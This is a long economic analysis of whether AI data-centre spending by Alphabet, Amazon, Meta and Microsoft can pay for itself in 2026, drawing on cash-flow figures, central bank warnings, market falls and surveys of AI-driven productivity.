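The two fears can apply to different companies. The hyperscalers need customers across the whole economy to earn back their spending, including hospitals, banks and builders, which Slok expects to adapt slowly. A software firm can get into trouble much sooner, if a few competitors use AI to build a cheaper product. Bloom said that friends with software start-ups reported effects from AI, but he put such firms at only 1% or 2% of the economy. If firms making up 2% of the economy had raised productivity by 15%, and nobody else had gained anything, the average gain would be 0.3%, almost exactly what the survey found. The low average is therefore less reassuring for software shareholders than it seems.

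The fears may also be compatible because they concern different periods. The hyperscalers are spending now and have to show a return within a few years, whereas a software company's share price depends on profits far into the future. In his August note, Slok reported that analysts expected both revenue and operating profit to fall at only 10 of more than 200 software and white-collar services companies over the next two years. He took this as a sign that analysts had not yet accounted for the danger in their forecasts. It could equally mean that any damage will come later.

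On 9 August Slok warned that the buyers of AI were still waiting for a payoff. Three days later he warned that markets might be underestimating how much AI would disrupt software and services firms. The two warnings are consistent if AI spreads quickly through software but slowly through most of the economy. Slok based the second warning on how particular companies could lose business, which the survey's averages for whole economies do not show.

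## Whether AI spending can pay for itself

The hyperscalers have to pay for their data centres however long their customers wait for a payoff, and in 2026 that cost rose faster than the cash coming in.

### Spending and cash since February

In February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion or so that year. Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion and Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, which leaves about $270 billion for Microsoft and Meta. *Big Tech approaches ‘red flag’ moment* (Edwards, 2026) gave a figure of $55 billion for Meta, from analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI. This may have been the increase in Meta's spending rather than the total, because a total of $55 billion would leave about $215 billion for Microsoft, more than Amazon planned to spend.

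The Evercore analysts were more worried about free cash flow, the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending. It was still positive for the hyperscalers as a group, but forecasts for the next 12 months had dropped below the lows of 2022, which the analysts called a "yellow flag". They expected Amazon to spend more cash than it earned in 2026. They said it would be a "red flag" if the whole group did so, and that a bubble would become more likely if AI shares kept rising even then. Some investors had similar doubts. In Bank of America's February survey of fund managers, the share who wanted companies to build up cash instead of raising capital spending rose from 26% to 35%.

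By November, free cash flow had turned negative for most American hyperscalers, according to European Central Bank (ECB) figures that Croucher reported. This doesn't necessarily meet Evercore's red flag, because one company with a large surplus could keep the group's total above zero.

Evercore had singled out Amazon, but Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative too. The table compares Alphabet's third quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, using figures from Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026) and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

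| Alphabet, $ billion | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 48.4 | 42.3 |
| Capital spending | 24.0 | 51.4 |
| Free cash flow | 24.5 | −9.1 |
| Operating profit | 31.2 | 40.6 |
| Depreciation | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Google Cloud revenue | about 15 | 30.7 |
| Google Cloud operating profit | 3.6 | 11.1 |

Alphabet's cash from operations fell although its operating profit rose by 30%, because it had more money tied up in inventory and unpaid customer bills. Some of that money should come back. Over the first nine months of the year, its operations brought in $127 billion, 13% more than in 2025, but it spent $132 billion on equipment and buildings.

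Alphabet has also raised its spending plans for 2026 to about $200 billion, roughly $20 billion more than it planned in February. To meet that forecast, it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that the company expects to spend $300 billion in 2027 and puts the hyperscalers' combined spending at $2 trillion in two years. The research firm TrendForce has a similar forecast for a wider group of nine companies, four of them Chinese, of $886.7 billion for 2026 and about $1.3 trillion for 2027, according to Subhani (2026) in *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype*.

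Most of this cost has yet to reduce reported profit, since Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was six times its depreciation. If Alphabet kept spending $51.4 billion a quarter, its depreciation would eventually rise to the same amount. Its operating profit before depreciation is now about $49 billion, so that much depreciation would wipe out all of today's profit, and Alphabet is counting on much higher revenue to cover it.

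### Where the money comes from

A company whose spending exceeds its cash flow can borrow, sell new shares, or rent from another company that borrows, and the hyperscalers have done all three.

In the third quarter, Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, more than four times its cash shortfall. In June it had announced that it was raising $84.8 billion from shareholders, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. A year earlier, it was buying back its own shares.

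The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, had predicted the move into debt. In its 7 January bulletin, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), its economists expected AI companies to need more money than their operations could supply. They judged the risks to the economy moderate, provided that AI firms met high expectations for their earnings. In March, BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) reported that the hyperscalers' bond sales had exceeded $100 billion in a year. The Bank of England now expects them to exceed $305 billion in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet have become the largest corporate borrowers in the euro bond market this year, according to Arise News' *AI spending by US tech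 giants could squeeze euro bond market*.

Some of the debt behind data centres is less visible than hyperscalers' bonds. A hyperscaler can sign a long lease on a data centre that another company will build, and the builder then borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the lease becomes a liability on the hyperscaler's balance sheet only when the data centre comes into use. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of Hyperion, Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. Meta kept the full debt off its balance sheet because the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the joint venture that built Hyperion. The lenders received 6.58% interest a year.

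Estimates of these commitments run to trillions of dollars, but they don't measure the same thing. The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026 at eight companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven. The Bank of England also counted more than $4 trillion, but it covered only hyperscalers and included their ordinary debts. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing alone, some running past 2031.

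If a company has signed a contract for chips that it will receive next year, the chips are probably already in its spending plan for that year, so adding its commitments to its planned spending would count them twice. But once it has signed, the company can no longer cancel the purchase. In February, investors could still suppose that the hyperscalers would cut back if returns disappointed. Once trillions of dollars were under contract, the hyperscalers could not do so quickly.

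### What $650 billion has to earn

Whether the spending pays depends on how long the assets last, what return investors require and how much of each dollar of revenue is left after running costs. The calculation is the same as for a mortgage with equal yearly payments:

yearly cost = *K* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

Here *K* is the sum spent, *r* the required return and *n* the life of the assets in years. Suppose the $650 billion buys assets that last six years on average, and investors want 10% a year. The yearly cost is

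$650 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10^−6) ≈ $149 billion

Six years is a compromise between the lifespans of chips, which can become obsolete within a few years, and buildings, which last longer. Microsoft said in the summer that it would spread the cost of its data centres over 25 years instead of 15. The 10% is higher than the 6.58% on the Hyperion bonds because shareholders take more risk than lenders and so expect to earn more.

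The revenue has to pay for electricity, staff and maintenance before it pays for the assets. Google Cloud's results give a rough guide to how much is left. Its operating margin was 36.2% after depreciation. If all of Alphabet's depreciation belonged to the cloud business, the margin before depreciation would be about 63%, and if none did, it would be 36%. At a margin of 50%, near the middle of that range, the companies would need about $298 billion of revenue a year for six years to pay for what they planned in February to spend in 2026.

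| Life of assets | Required return | Margin before depreciation | Yearly cost | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 10% | 50% | $149 billion | $298 billion |
| 4 years | 10% | 50% | $205 billion | $410 billion |
| 10 years | 10% | 50% | $106 billion | $212 billion |
| 6 years | 6.5% | 50% | $134 billion | $269 billion |
| 6 years | 15% | 50% | $172 billion | $344 billion |
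| 6 years | 10% | 35% | $149 billion | $426 billion |
| 10 years | 6.5% | 63% | $90 billion | $144 billion |
| 4 years | 15% | 35% | $228 billion | $650 billion |

The yearly cost depends more on how long the chips last than on how long the buildings do. Suppose 60% of the money goes on chips and other equipment that last five years, and 40% on buildings that last 15. Stretching the buildings' life to 25 years, as Microsoft has done in its accounts, lowers the yearly cost by about $6 billion. If the equipment lasts four years instead of five, the yearly cost rises by about $20 billion.

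Each of these figures covers a single year's spending. On the first row's assumptions, $2 trillion of spending over two years would need about $920 billion of revenue a year. Croucher reported forecasts, cited by the ECB, that the biggest American technology firms could spend about $5.5 trillion by 2030. If all the assets bought with that money were in use at once, they would need about $2.5 trillion of revenue a year.

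### What the executives' forecast implies

Yotzov and colleagues' survey gives a rough measure of what customers might gain. The executives expected AI to raise output by 0.76% over three years. The four countries together produce about $42 trillion a year (about $31 trillion in the United States, $5 trillion in Germany, $4 trillion in Britain and $2 trillion in Australia), so a rise of 0.76% would be worth about $320 billion a year.

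That average gives American firms too little weight. With each country's own forecast, the expected extra output is about $410 billion. AI suppliers would have to collect nearly three-quarters of it to earn $298 billion, which would pay only for the 2026 plan. If $2 trillion were spent over two years, the revenue needed would be more than double the expected extra output.

The comparison, which looks bad for the hyperscalers, leaves out the wages their customers would save. The executives also expected their firms to employ fewer people while producing slightly more. If wages are about 60% of output, the expected job cuts would save firms roughly $255 billion a year, again using each country's own forecast. Their total gain would then be about $660 billion, and $298 billion is less than half of that.

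AI suppliers can also earn revenue that does not have to come from the surveyed firms' gains. They sell worldwide, and the four countries produce only a little over a third of world output. If AI raised output everywhere by 0.76%, the gain would be about $900 billion a year. Households also pay for chatbots, and Alphabet and Meta can earn a return by selling more advertising.

Other differences make the hyperscalers' position worse. The survey counted robots, driverless vehicles and older kinds of machine learning as AI, and much of this earns the hyperscalers nothing. Customers won't pay suppliers most of what they gain from AI, and won't have to if suppliers compete on price. Some of what they do pay will go to AI model developers and consultants, who have their own costs.

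The forecasts could easily be wrong. If AI's effect over the next three years matched only the 0.29% that executives reported for the past three, the extra output in the four countries would be about $120 billion a year, well short of the revenue needed. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* found that studies of single tasks often report time savings of 20% to 50%, while estimates of productivity growth for the whole economy tend to be below 1%, presumably per year. The executives' forecast of about 0.5% a year fits within that range. Three years of growth at 1%, the top of that range, would raise output by 3%, or nearly $1.3 trillion a year in the four countries, which would make even $2 trillion of spending look affordable.

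The survey therefore doesn't show whether AI spending will pay for itself. If the executives' forecasts are right, suppliers can afford the 2026 plan if they can charge customers for a large part of the benefit. They can afford the plans for 2027 and beyond only if customers gain much more than the executives expected, or if much of the suppliers' revenue comes from other sources.

### The central banks' warnings in November

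Both central banks took the possibility of a large payoff seriously. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that AI may deliver large productivity gains and that optimism about it has supported investment and growth. But the ECB believes share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations", while the companies keep adding debt.

The ECB also worried about circular financing, such as Nvidia's investment in its customer OpenAI, because the seller's own money then funds part of the demand for its chips. Alphabet and Amazon also record gains when their stakes in Anthropic rise in value, which increases their profits without any sales to customers. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, wrote in the foreword that such deals were making true demand hard to gauge.

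The ECB warned that markets would be vulnerable if news on "the rate and form of AI adoption" disappointed, because investors might then lower their forecasts of company profits. A survey of AI's customers could lower share prices in this way. Yotzov and colleagues' results on adoption were mixed, since 69% of firms were already using AI but most had seen no benefit from it. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB also saw a danger in competition from cheaper AI models. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) adds that the ECB thought a wave of very large stock market listings could be a sign of exuberance late in a boom.

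The Bank of England had been more direct about productivity in July, when its Financial Policy Committee referred to "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains" (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026, *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*). Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, concentrates on financing, which the Bank calls "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank feared that trouble in one market would spread to others more easily. It thought doubts about how much AI investment would add to future earnings had contributed to swings in share prices, but found that the damage to other markets had so far been limited.

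Central banks publish these reports to describe what could go wrong, and neither bank estimated how likely a crash was. The ECB's comparison with the dotcom and subprime bubbles was about the rapid shift into debt, which affects who loses money if the returns disappoint. When a company pays for a failed project from its profits, its shareholders lose money. If it borrowed, the pension funds, insurers and banks that lent to it may lose money too.

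### The falls from June to November

AI shares fell heavily several more times after February. The November losses were much larger than the trillion dollars Asia Financial reported.

| Fall | Size | Causes that reporters and analysts named | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Nasdaq down over 2% in a day, Micron over 13% | Doubts about AI spending, nerves before Micron's results | Further falls in July |
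| July | Nasdaq down 10% from its June peak by 29 July | Spending outpacing earnings, hedge funds selling, a Chinese chip listing | Recovery in August, record close on 6 October |
| October | Kospi down nearly 16% in the month, Alphabet 12.6% in a day | Negative cash flow, fears about returns and chip demand | Nasdaq about 7% below its record on 4 November |
| 5 November | Nasdaq down 5.5%, or $2.5 trillion | US midterm elections, limits on data centres, financing, interest rates | A larger fall two weeks later |
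| 16–20 November | Nasdaq down 10%, or over $4 trillion | Anthropic's listing, interest rates, Nvidia's leadership crisis | Partial rebound from 23 November |

In June the selling began with Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns an AI business, and moved to chipmakers the next day. Samsung and SK Hynix each fell 12%. Micron's shares had risen by close to 800% in a year, so its shareholders had a lot to lose if its results disappointed. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson, who had also commented on February's falls, described a market swinging between the belief that AI would "increase productivity" and the belief that it was "a big waste of time". His remark, reported in Michigan Public's *Is AI 'one big bubble'?* (2026), is the clearest mention of productivity in the accounts of any of these falls, but he was describing a general mood and cited no survey or statistic.

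July's fall had more to do with how investors had placed their money. According to Subhani, large hedge funds that had led the rally sold technology shares at unprecedented speed in the last week of the month. Shares in the Chinese memory-chip maker ChangXin rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading, 27 July, which led investors to sell shares in its rivals. Prices recovered after Amazon and Microsoft published strong results. SpaceX's results also beat forecasts, but its shares fell because it had spent more than $18 billion in the quarter.

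The best example of investors' fear about returns came in October. Alphabet reported negative cash flow after trading closed on the 28th, and its shares fell 12.64% the next day. Estimates of the loss in market value ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Both figures are well above the $357 billion that Microsoft lost in one day in January. AsiaOne's *Stocks sink, bonds leap as AI giants' spending spooks investors* (2026) quoted Chris Weston of the broker Pepperstone, who said investors were asking whether shareholders would earn "an adequate return" more than they were doubting that companies could finance the AI buildout. The same article reported that Amazon's shares had dropped 7% in late trading.

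Neither higher interest rates nor weak chip sales can explain the October fall. The yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped by about 0.37 percentage points over the month, to 4.91%, which should have helped AI shares. CNA's *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?* (2026) pointed out in mid-October that chipmakers were earning record profits while their shares fell.

Alphabet's results also gave investors a reason to fear disruption. Google Search revenue grew 12%, below the 15% analysts had expected, and David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told clients that people feared AI was eating into the search business. Alphabet could therefore lose search revenue to AI and also fail to earn enough from its own AI spending, which is another reason to think the two fears can both be right.

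On 5 November, investors were reacting mainly to politics. Democrats had won widely in the US midterm elections, including many governorships, and investors expected them to restrict the building of data centres. Lee (2026), in *Investors wipe US$2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears*, also mentioned that smaller AI firms were finding it harder to raise money at high interest rates. An index of chipmakers' shares briefly fell by more than 10% that day, according to Reuters' *Tech-stock rout accelerates retreat from the AI trade* (2026).

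The biggest fall came in the week when Anthropic listed its shares in the largest initial public offering ever. Ten-year bond yields were near 5%. Nvidia had just reported revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, but its shares fell 23% that week after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, quit over a personal scandal. The board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and the shares rose sharply. The Bank of England thought hedge funds had made the recent falls worse by selling to reduce their borrowing.

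None of the reports on these falls named the NBER survey or any new measurement of productivity as a cause. Investors reacted to cash flow, debt, elections and the fate of one chief executive, all of which they could see on a particular day. Productivity matters to every forecast of AI revenue, but evidence about it arrives slowly, and investors can seldom learn much from it about a single company. If the survey had been able to take a trillion dollars off share prices in February, similar evidence would probably have been among the causes of at least one of the five later falls.

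### Is it a bubble?

The best evidence against a bubble is that customers are buying. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year and its operating profit tripled. Its margin widened to 36.2%, though investors had worried that it had peaked. A business that had built too much would normally have to cut its prices, which would shrink its margin. Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut quoted, said of Alphabet that "this is a 'how do we pay for it' problem" rather than one of weak demand. The ECB also acknowledged that the hyperscalers' earnings had so far broadly kept up with expectations.

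Negative free cash flow is also partly a choice. Alphabet's operations still bring in over $40 billion in cash a quarter, and it would have a large surplus again if it cut its spending to the level of a year ago. Few of the companies that failed after the dotcom boom had another business that could have covered their losses. In February Evercore found that the hyperscalers carried less debt than the median company in the S&P 500, though they have borrowed heavily since.

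The kind of lender matters as well. In a paper for an ECB forum, Slok (2026) argued that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are providing much of the money. Unlike bank depositors, they can't demand it back overnight, and a pension fund that must pay people in 20 years is well suited to owning a building that lasts 20 years. This is convincing for buildings and power supplies, but much less so for chips. The ECB's parallels with 2008 included loans that outlast the assets they paid for.

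Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from the hyperscalers' capital spending, so it shows that they are still buying chips but is only weak evidence of whether their customers will pay enough for the computing. Cloud revenue is better evidence, but some of it comes from AI developers that are spending investors' money. If those investors stopped funding them, part of the demand would disappear even if ordinary firms kept using AI as before.

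Both sides can cite the telecoms network boom of the late 1990s as a precedent. Companies laid far more cable than anyone needed at the time, and many went bankrupt. Demand eventually caught up and the networks proved useful, as Croucher noted, but often under new owners.

Alphabet spent about $91 billion on assets in 2025. On the earlier assumptions of a six-year life, a 10% return and a 50% margin, that spending needs to bring in about $42 billion of revenue a year. Google Cloud's growth more than covers that, since its annualized revenue in the third quarter was about $62 billion higher than a year earlier. Some of the growth came from selling chips, which cost money to make, but some of the assets also serve Search and YouTube, so the cloud business does not have to pay for all of them.

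Alphabet's spending through the end of 2025 therefore showed little sign of a bubble. Its later plans are riskier. On the same assumptions, the $200 billion planned for 2026 would require about $92 billion of new revenue a year, about 1.5 times what Google Cloud added in the past year. The $300 billion planned for 2027 would require another $138 billion a year, more than Google Cloud's entire current annual revenue.

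## What later surveys and statistics say about productivity

Whether customers will pay for the data centres depends partly on whether AI has begun to raise their productivity. Most of the evidence published since February suggests small gains, though somewhat larger than Yotzov and colleagues reported. Much of it is based on data no more recent than theirs.

### Another survey of American executives

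Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 734 senior financial executives, most of them finance chiefs, in late 2025. Most respondents came from the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Richmond and Atlanta Feds, and the rest had ties to Duke, Nasdaq or the professional association FEI. The researchers revised the paper in May 2026, but the executives answered at about the same time as those in the February survey, so the paper's more positive results can't reflect any improvement since then.

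The researchers asked executives how AI had changed 11 things about their company in 2025, including revenue, employment, output per worker and the speed of decisions, and what change they expected in 2026. The executives chose from seven answers, from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%. To calculate averages, the researchers used the midpoint of each range, so a rise of "1 to 5%" became 3%. They counted "little to no change" as zero and the top answer as 15%.

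Firms with fewer than 500 employees reported that AI had raised output per worker by 1.67% in 2025, and larger firms reported 2.10%. The average was about 1.8%. Both groups expected about 3% in 2026.

The researchers also estimated the productivity gain indirectly, by subtracting AI's effect on employment from its effect on revenue. For example, a firm that credits AI with 1.5% more revenue and 0.3% fewer employees has an implied gain of 1.8%. The average implied gain for 2025 was 0.6%, a third of the roughly 1.8% that executives believed AI had added to their staff's productivity. For 2026, their forecasts implied a gain of 1.8%.

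Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue is probably delayed, because staff spend time experimenting and learning, and better products take a while to sell. In all four sectors they studied, the gain executives reported for 2025 was close to the implied gain for 2026, which fits a one-year delay. But the 2026 figure is the same executives' forecast from the same questionnaire, so it shows only that they expected the revenue to come. Optimism could produce the same gap, and so could saved time that firms never turned into sales.

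The paper also has figures on what firms pay for AI, which the February survey did not collect. The median small firm expected to spend $12,500 in 2026 and the median large firm $300,000, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. The median per employee was $357 at small firms and $258 at large ones. At $300 for each of America's roughly 160 million workers, the total would be about $48 billion a year, a sixth of the $298 billion of revenue that the hyperscalers' 2026 plan might need. The true total is higher because some firms spend far more than the median. About 30% of large firms planned to spend over $1 million.

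Firms keep adopting AI without seeing results partly because these sums are small. For an employee who costs $80,000 a year, $357 is less than half of one percent, so a gain too small for an executive to notice could pay for the subscription.

### Why the two surveys disagree

| | February survey, US firms | Baslandze, reported gain | Baslandze, implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Sales per employee | Output per worker | Revenue growth minus employment growth |
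| Past period | Three years | 2025 | 2025 |
| Average past gain | 0.24% | About 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Future period | Three years | 2026 | 2026 |
| Average expected gain | 2.25% | About 3% | 1.8% |

The implied gain of 0.6% is a fairer comparison with the February survey's 0.24% than the 1.8% figure is, because sales per employee also depends on revenue and headcount. The February figure covers three years instead of one, but the two periods would show similar gains if most of AI's effect came in 2025.

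Differences in scoring explain very little. If none of the American executives in the February survey reported a loss, nearly all of the 9% who saw an effect must have chosen the smaller gain, because the average was only 0.24%. In that case, Baslandze and colleagues' scoring would raise the average only to about 0.3%.

The two surveys' results also differ by more than can be explained by one publishing averages and the other emphasising the share of firms with no effect. If 91% of Baslandze and colleagues' executives had reported no change in output per worker, and all the others had chosen the top answer, the average would have been 9% × 15%, or 1.35%. The actual average was higher, so more than 9% must have reported a gain. If every firm that gained had chosen "1 to 5%", about 60% of firms would have had to gain to produce that average.

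The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. "Output per worker" can mean how much people get done, including reports and drafts that no customer buys, and the questionnaire listed it alongside decision speed and time spent on valuable tasks. The researchers also left out "not sure" answers, which would raise the average if most unsure executives worked at firms where AI had done little. Executives who joined through a professional network may also be more enthusiastic about AI than those in the Atlanta Fed's panel, though the paper includes no test of this.

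The surveys agree much more closely about jobs. Executives in Baslandze and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce American employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs. Firms using AI to develop products or reach customers tended to report larger implied productivity gains, while those that mainly wanted to cut labour costs did not.

### What executives tell investors

Listed companies usually hold a conference call after publishing their quarterly results, in which executives answer analysts' questions. For *AI and Productivity* (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, one of the US central bank's regional banks, studied about 490,000 transcripts of these calls from 5,198 American companies between 2000 and 2025. They extracted every sentence containing words such as "productive" or "efficiency", plus the sentences on either side. They then used a small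 language model, Qwen3-3B, to discard irrelevant passages, such as those about a "productive meeting", and to classify the rest by whether they mentioned AI, whether they described productivity as rising or falling, and whether they referred to the past, present or future.

This left about 911,000 sentences. The share mentioning AI rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to about 15% at the end of 2025. About 95% of these referred to future gains, and the pattern was the same in 2023 and 2025. If the promises of 2023 had come true on a large scale, more executives should have been describing results by 2025.

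Executives often talk about the future on these calls anyway, including in about three-quarters of their other sentences about productivity. They also have an interest in sounding hopeful to shareholders. That interest makes the shortage of past-tense claims more significant, because a company that could already show a large gain from AI would have good reason to announce it.

Serdar Ozkan, one of the economists, offered another explanation to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*. AI may be making some things, such as marketing materials, so abundant that they lose their value. The gain could then be missing from both executive surveys, as it could when accountancy firms compete away their savings. It is less likely to be missing from official statistics, which adjust output for changes in prices. That would happen only if statisticians did not record the full fall in prices, which is quite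 possible for products that change so quickly.

### Did American productivity growth double?

Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gave the most optimistic reading of the official figures the day before the survey came out. He estimated that American productivity had grown by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average of 1.4%. His argument, reported by Jason Ma (2026) in the Fortune article *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, was based on a revision to the employment figures. The government had cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters' running estimates put fourth-quarter economic growth at 3.7%. More output from fewer workers than previously estimated means higher productivity. Brynjolfsson concluded that the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", but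 said several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm a trend.

He was right about the employment figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates labour productivity by dividing output by hours worked. In March, BLS (2026) lowered its estimates of hours for every quarter from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Its output estimates did not change, so its productivity estimates rose.

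But output in the fourth quarter was weaker than he had expected. According to the August edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output in the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about three-quarters of the economy, grew at an annual rate of only 1.3% in that quarter. The November edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which includes a later revision, gives these growth rates for the sector's productivity:

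| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Annual average, end of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Annual average, end of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Annual average since 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity growth of 2.3% is about 1.6 times Brynjolfsson's ten-year average, so growth increased but did not double. Productivity grew faster in 2024, when fewer firms were using AI, and its growth has slowed a little since, which makes it harder to credit AI with the improvement.

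Productivity growth varies so much from quarter to quarter that a single figure can mislead. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. According to the August figures, the rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, 1.6% in the fourth quarter and 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. BLS will revise the 3.6% figure on 8 December.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

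The clearest sign of an effect is in the information sector, which includes software, telecoms and publishing. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics noted in February that output in information and communication technology had risen in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He blamed earlier job cuts on overhiring during the pandemic, but thought this no longer explained the recent ones, because firms were still cutting jobs during a boom. He concluded that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth". In October the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reported that the sector's productivity had grown much faster since generative AI appeared than it usually did, and much faster than the whole economy's.

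But this sector sells AI as well as using it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board staff, found that companies developing AI models already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. When those companies' sales rise sharply and they hire few people, the industry's productivity rises even if their customers gain nothing. The hyperscalers' shareholders need customers such as hospitals and banks to benefit too. Lichtenberg reports that the Kansas City Fed found the recent improvement in productivity "not yet broad-based", with a few industries producing most of it.

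The Boston Fed's *Fed presidents* (2026) reports that Boston Fed president Susan Collins and Richmond Fed president Tom Barkin said on 25 February that AI was not yet driving the surge in productivity, but might later. By June, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026), some officials saw clearer evidence that AI investment was raising demand for workers and equipment than that it was raising productivity across the economy. Alberto Musalem of the St. Louis Fed called it "risky to rely on the prospect of higher productivity growth" to bring down inflation.

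Economists can test this by splitting labour productivity growth into parts:

growth in output per hour = more capital per worker + more intensive use of workers and equipment + a more skilled workforce + adjusted total factor productivity

The last item is whatever the others do not explain. A new technology that lets people produce more with the same equipment and effort should appear there. The San Francisco Fed estimates, in a figure quoted by the St. Louis Fed, that this item grew by only 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026. Business-sector output per hour grew by 3.0% over the same period in BLS's August figures, so almost all of the growth came from the other three items. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) also cites Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to higher investment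 and heavier use of equipment and labour.

Some of that investment is in AI. A new data centre increases capital per worker and so may raise measured labour productivity, even if the firms that rent it don't benefit. The estimate of 0.07% therefore doesn't show that AI contributed nothing to growth. It is more informative about AI's customers, because most of them rent AI instead of buying equipment. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, additional capital explained only about 15% of the implied gain at the average firm. If the rest of their 0.6% gain were typical of the economy, AI should have added about 0.5% to total factor productivity in 2025. The San Francisco Fed's estimate is hard to reconcile with that, unless something else reduced productivity.

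This test is rough because the two periods overlap by only three quarters, Baslandze and colleagues measured revenue rather than output, and estimates of total factor productivity often change. If AI follows a J-curve, adopting it may also be lowering measured productivity for now.

Carollo and colleagues published their paper on 12 November but had finished most of the analysis in June. They concluded that AI's effect on national productivity was still small and that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread, but they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects eventually.

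### Newer evidence from firms and workers

The best update to the February survey comes from its British panel. The Bank of England reported in November that British firms put AI's effect on their productivity over the past three years at around 0.5%, up from 0.29% in the winter. The newer period leaves out most of 2023, when few firms were using generative AI, and adds most of 2026. If AI contributed nothing in the months dropped, firms gained about 0.2% in roughly nine months, or a little under 0.3% a year. That is less than half the roughly 0.6% a year they had forecast in the winter.

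*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), written for Eurochambres, an association of chambers of commerce, found a clearer link between AI adoption and labour productivity. It compared the two between 2021 and 2025 using a fixed-effects regression, which removes lasting differences, such as one country always being richer than another. Productivity rose more where adoption rose more, especially for image recognition and process automation.

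That result doesn't show whether the technology caused the improvement, since businesses that are already improving can better afford new technology. It is also weak evidence about chatbots, because image recognition was in commercial use long before ChatGPT. The February survey counted these older technologies as AI too, and most executives still reported no effect.

One reason the gains remain small may be that many workers don't use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a national survey of American workers, found that workers use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half do. People doing nearly the same job differ widely in whether they use AI at all. A company can therefore truthfully report that it uses AI while most of its work is unchanged.

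### What better AI agents change

Researchers collected the last answers for the February survey in January 2026, and the questions about past effects covered 2023 to 2025. For most of that time, firms that used generative AI had chatbots that helped people write. AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own have improved a lot since then, as the jump in Remote Labor Index scores shows. Carollo and colleagues also cite evidence from the evaluation group METR that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks.

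The survey is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do for a firm today. It doesn't follow that firms have already gained, because a firm's gain depends on more than the quality of the model. Suppose AI can help with 20% of a company's working hours, 40% of the staff use it for that work, and it saves them a quarter of the time. The saving is

20% × 40% × 25% = 2% of working hours

If the company turns half of the saved time into extra output, its productivity rises by about 1%. The gain would double if a better model saved half the time instead of a quarter, or if 80% of the staff, instead of 40%, used the old model. A better model may also help with more kinds of work, but the company has to reorganise that work before it benefits.

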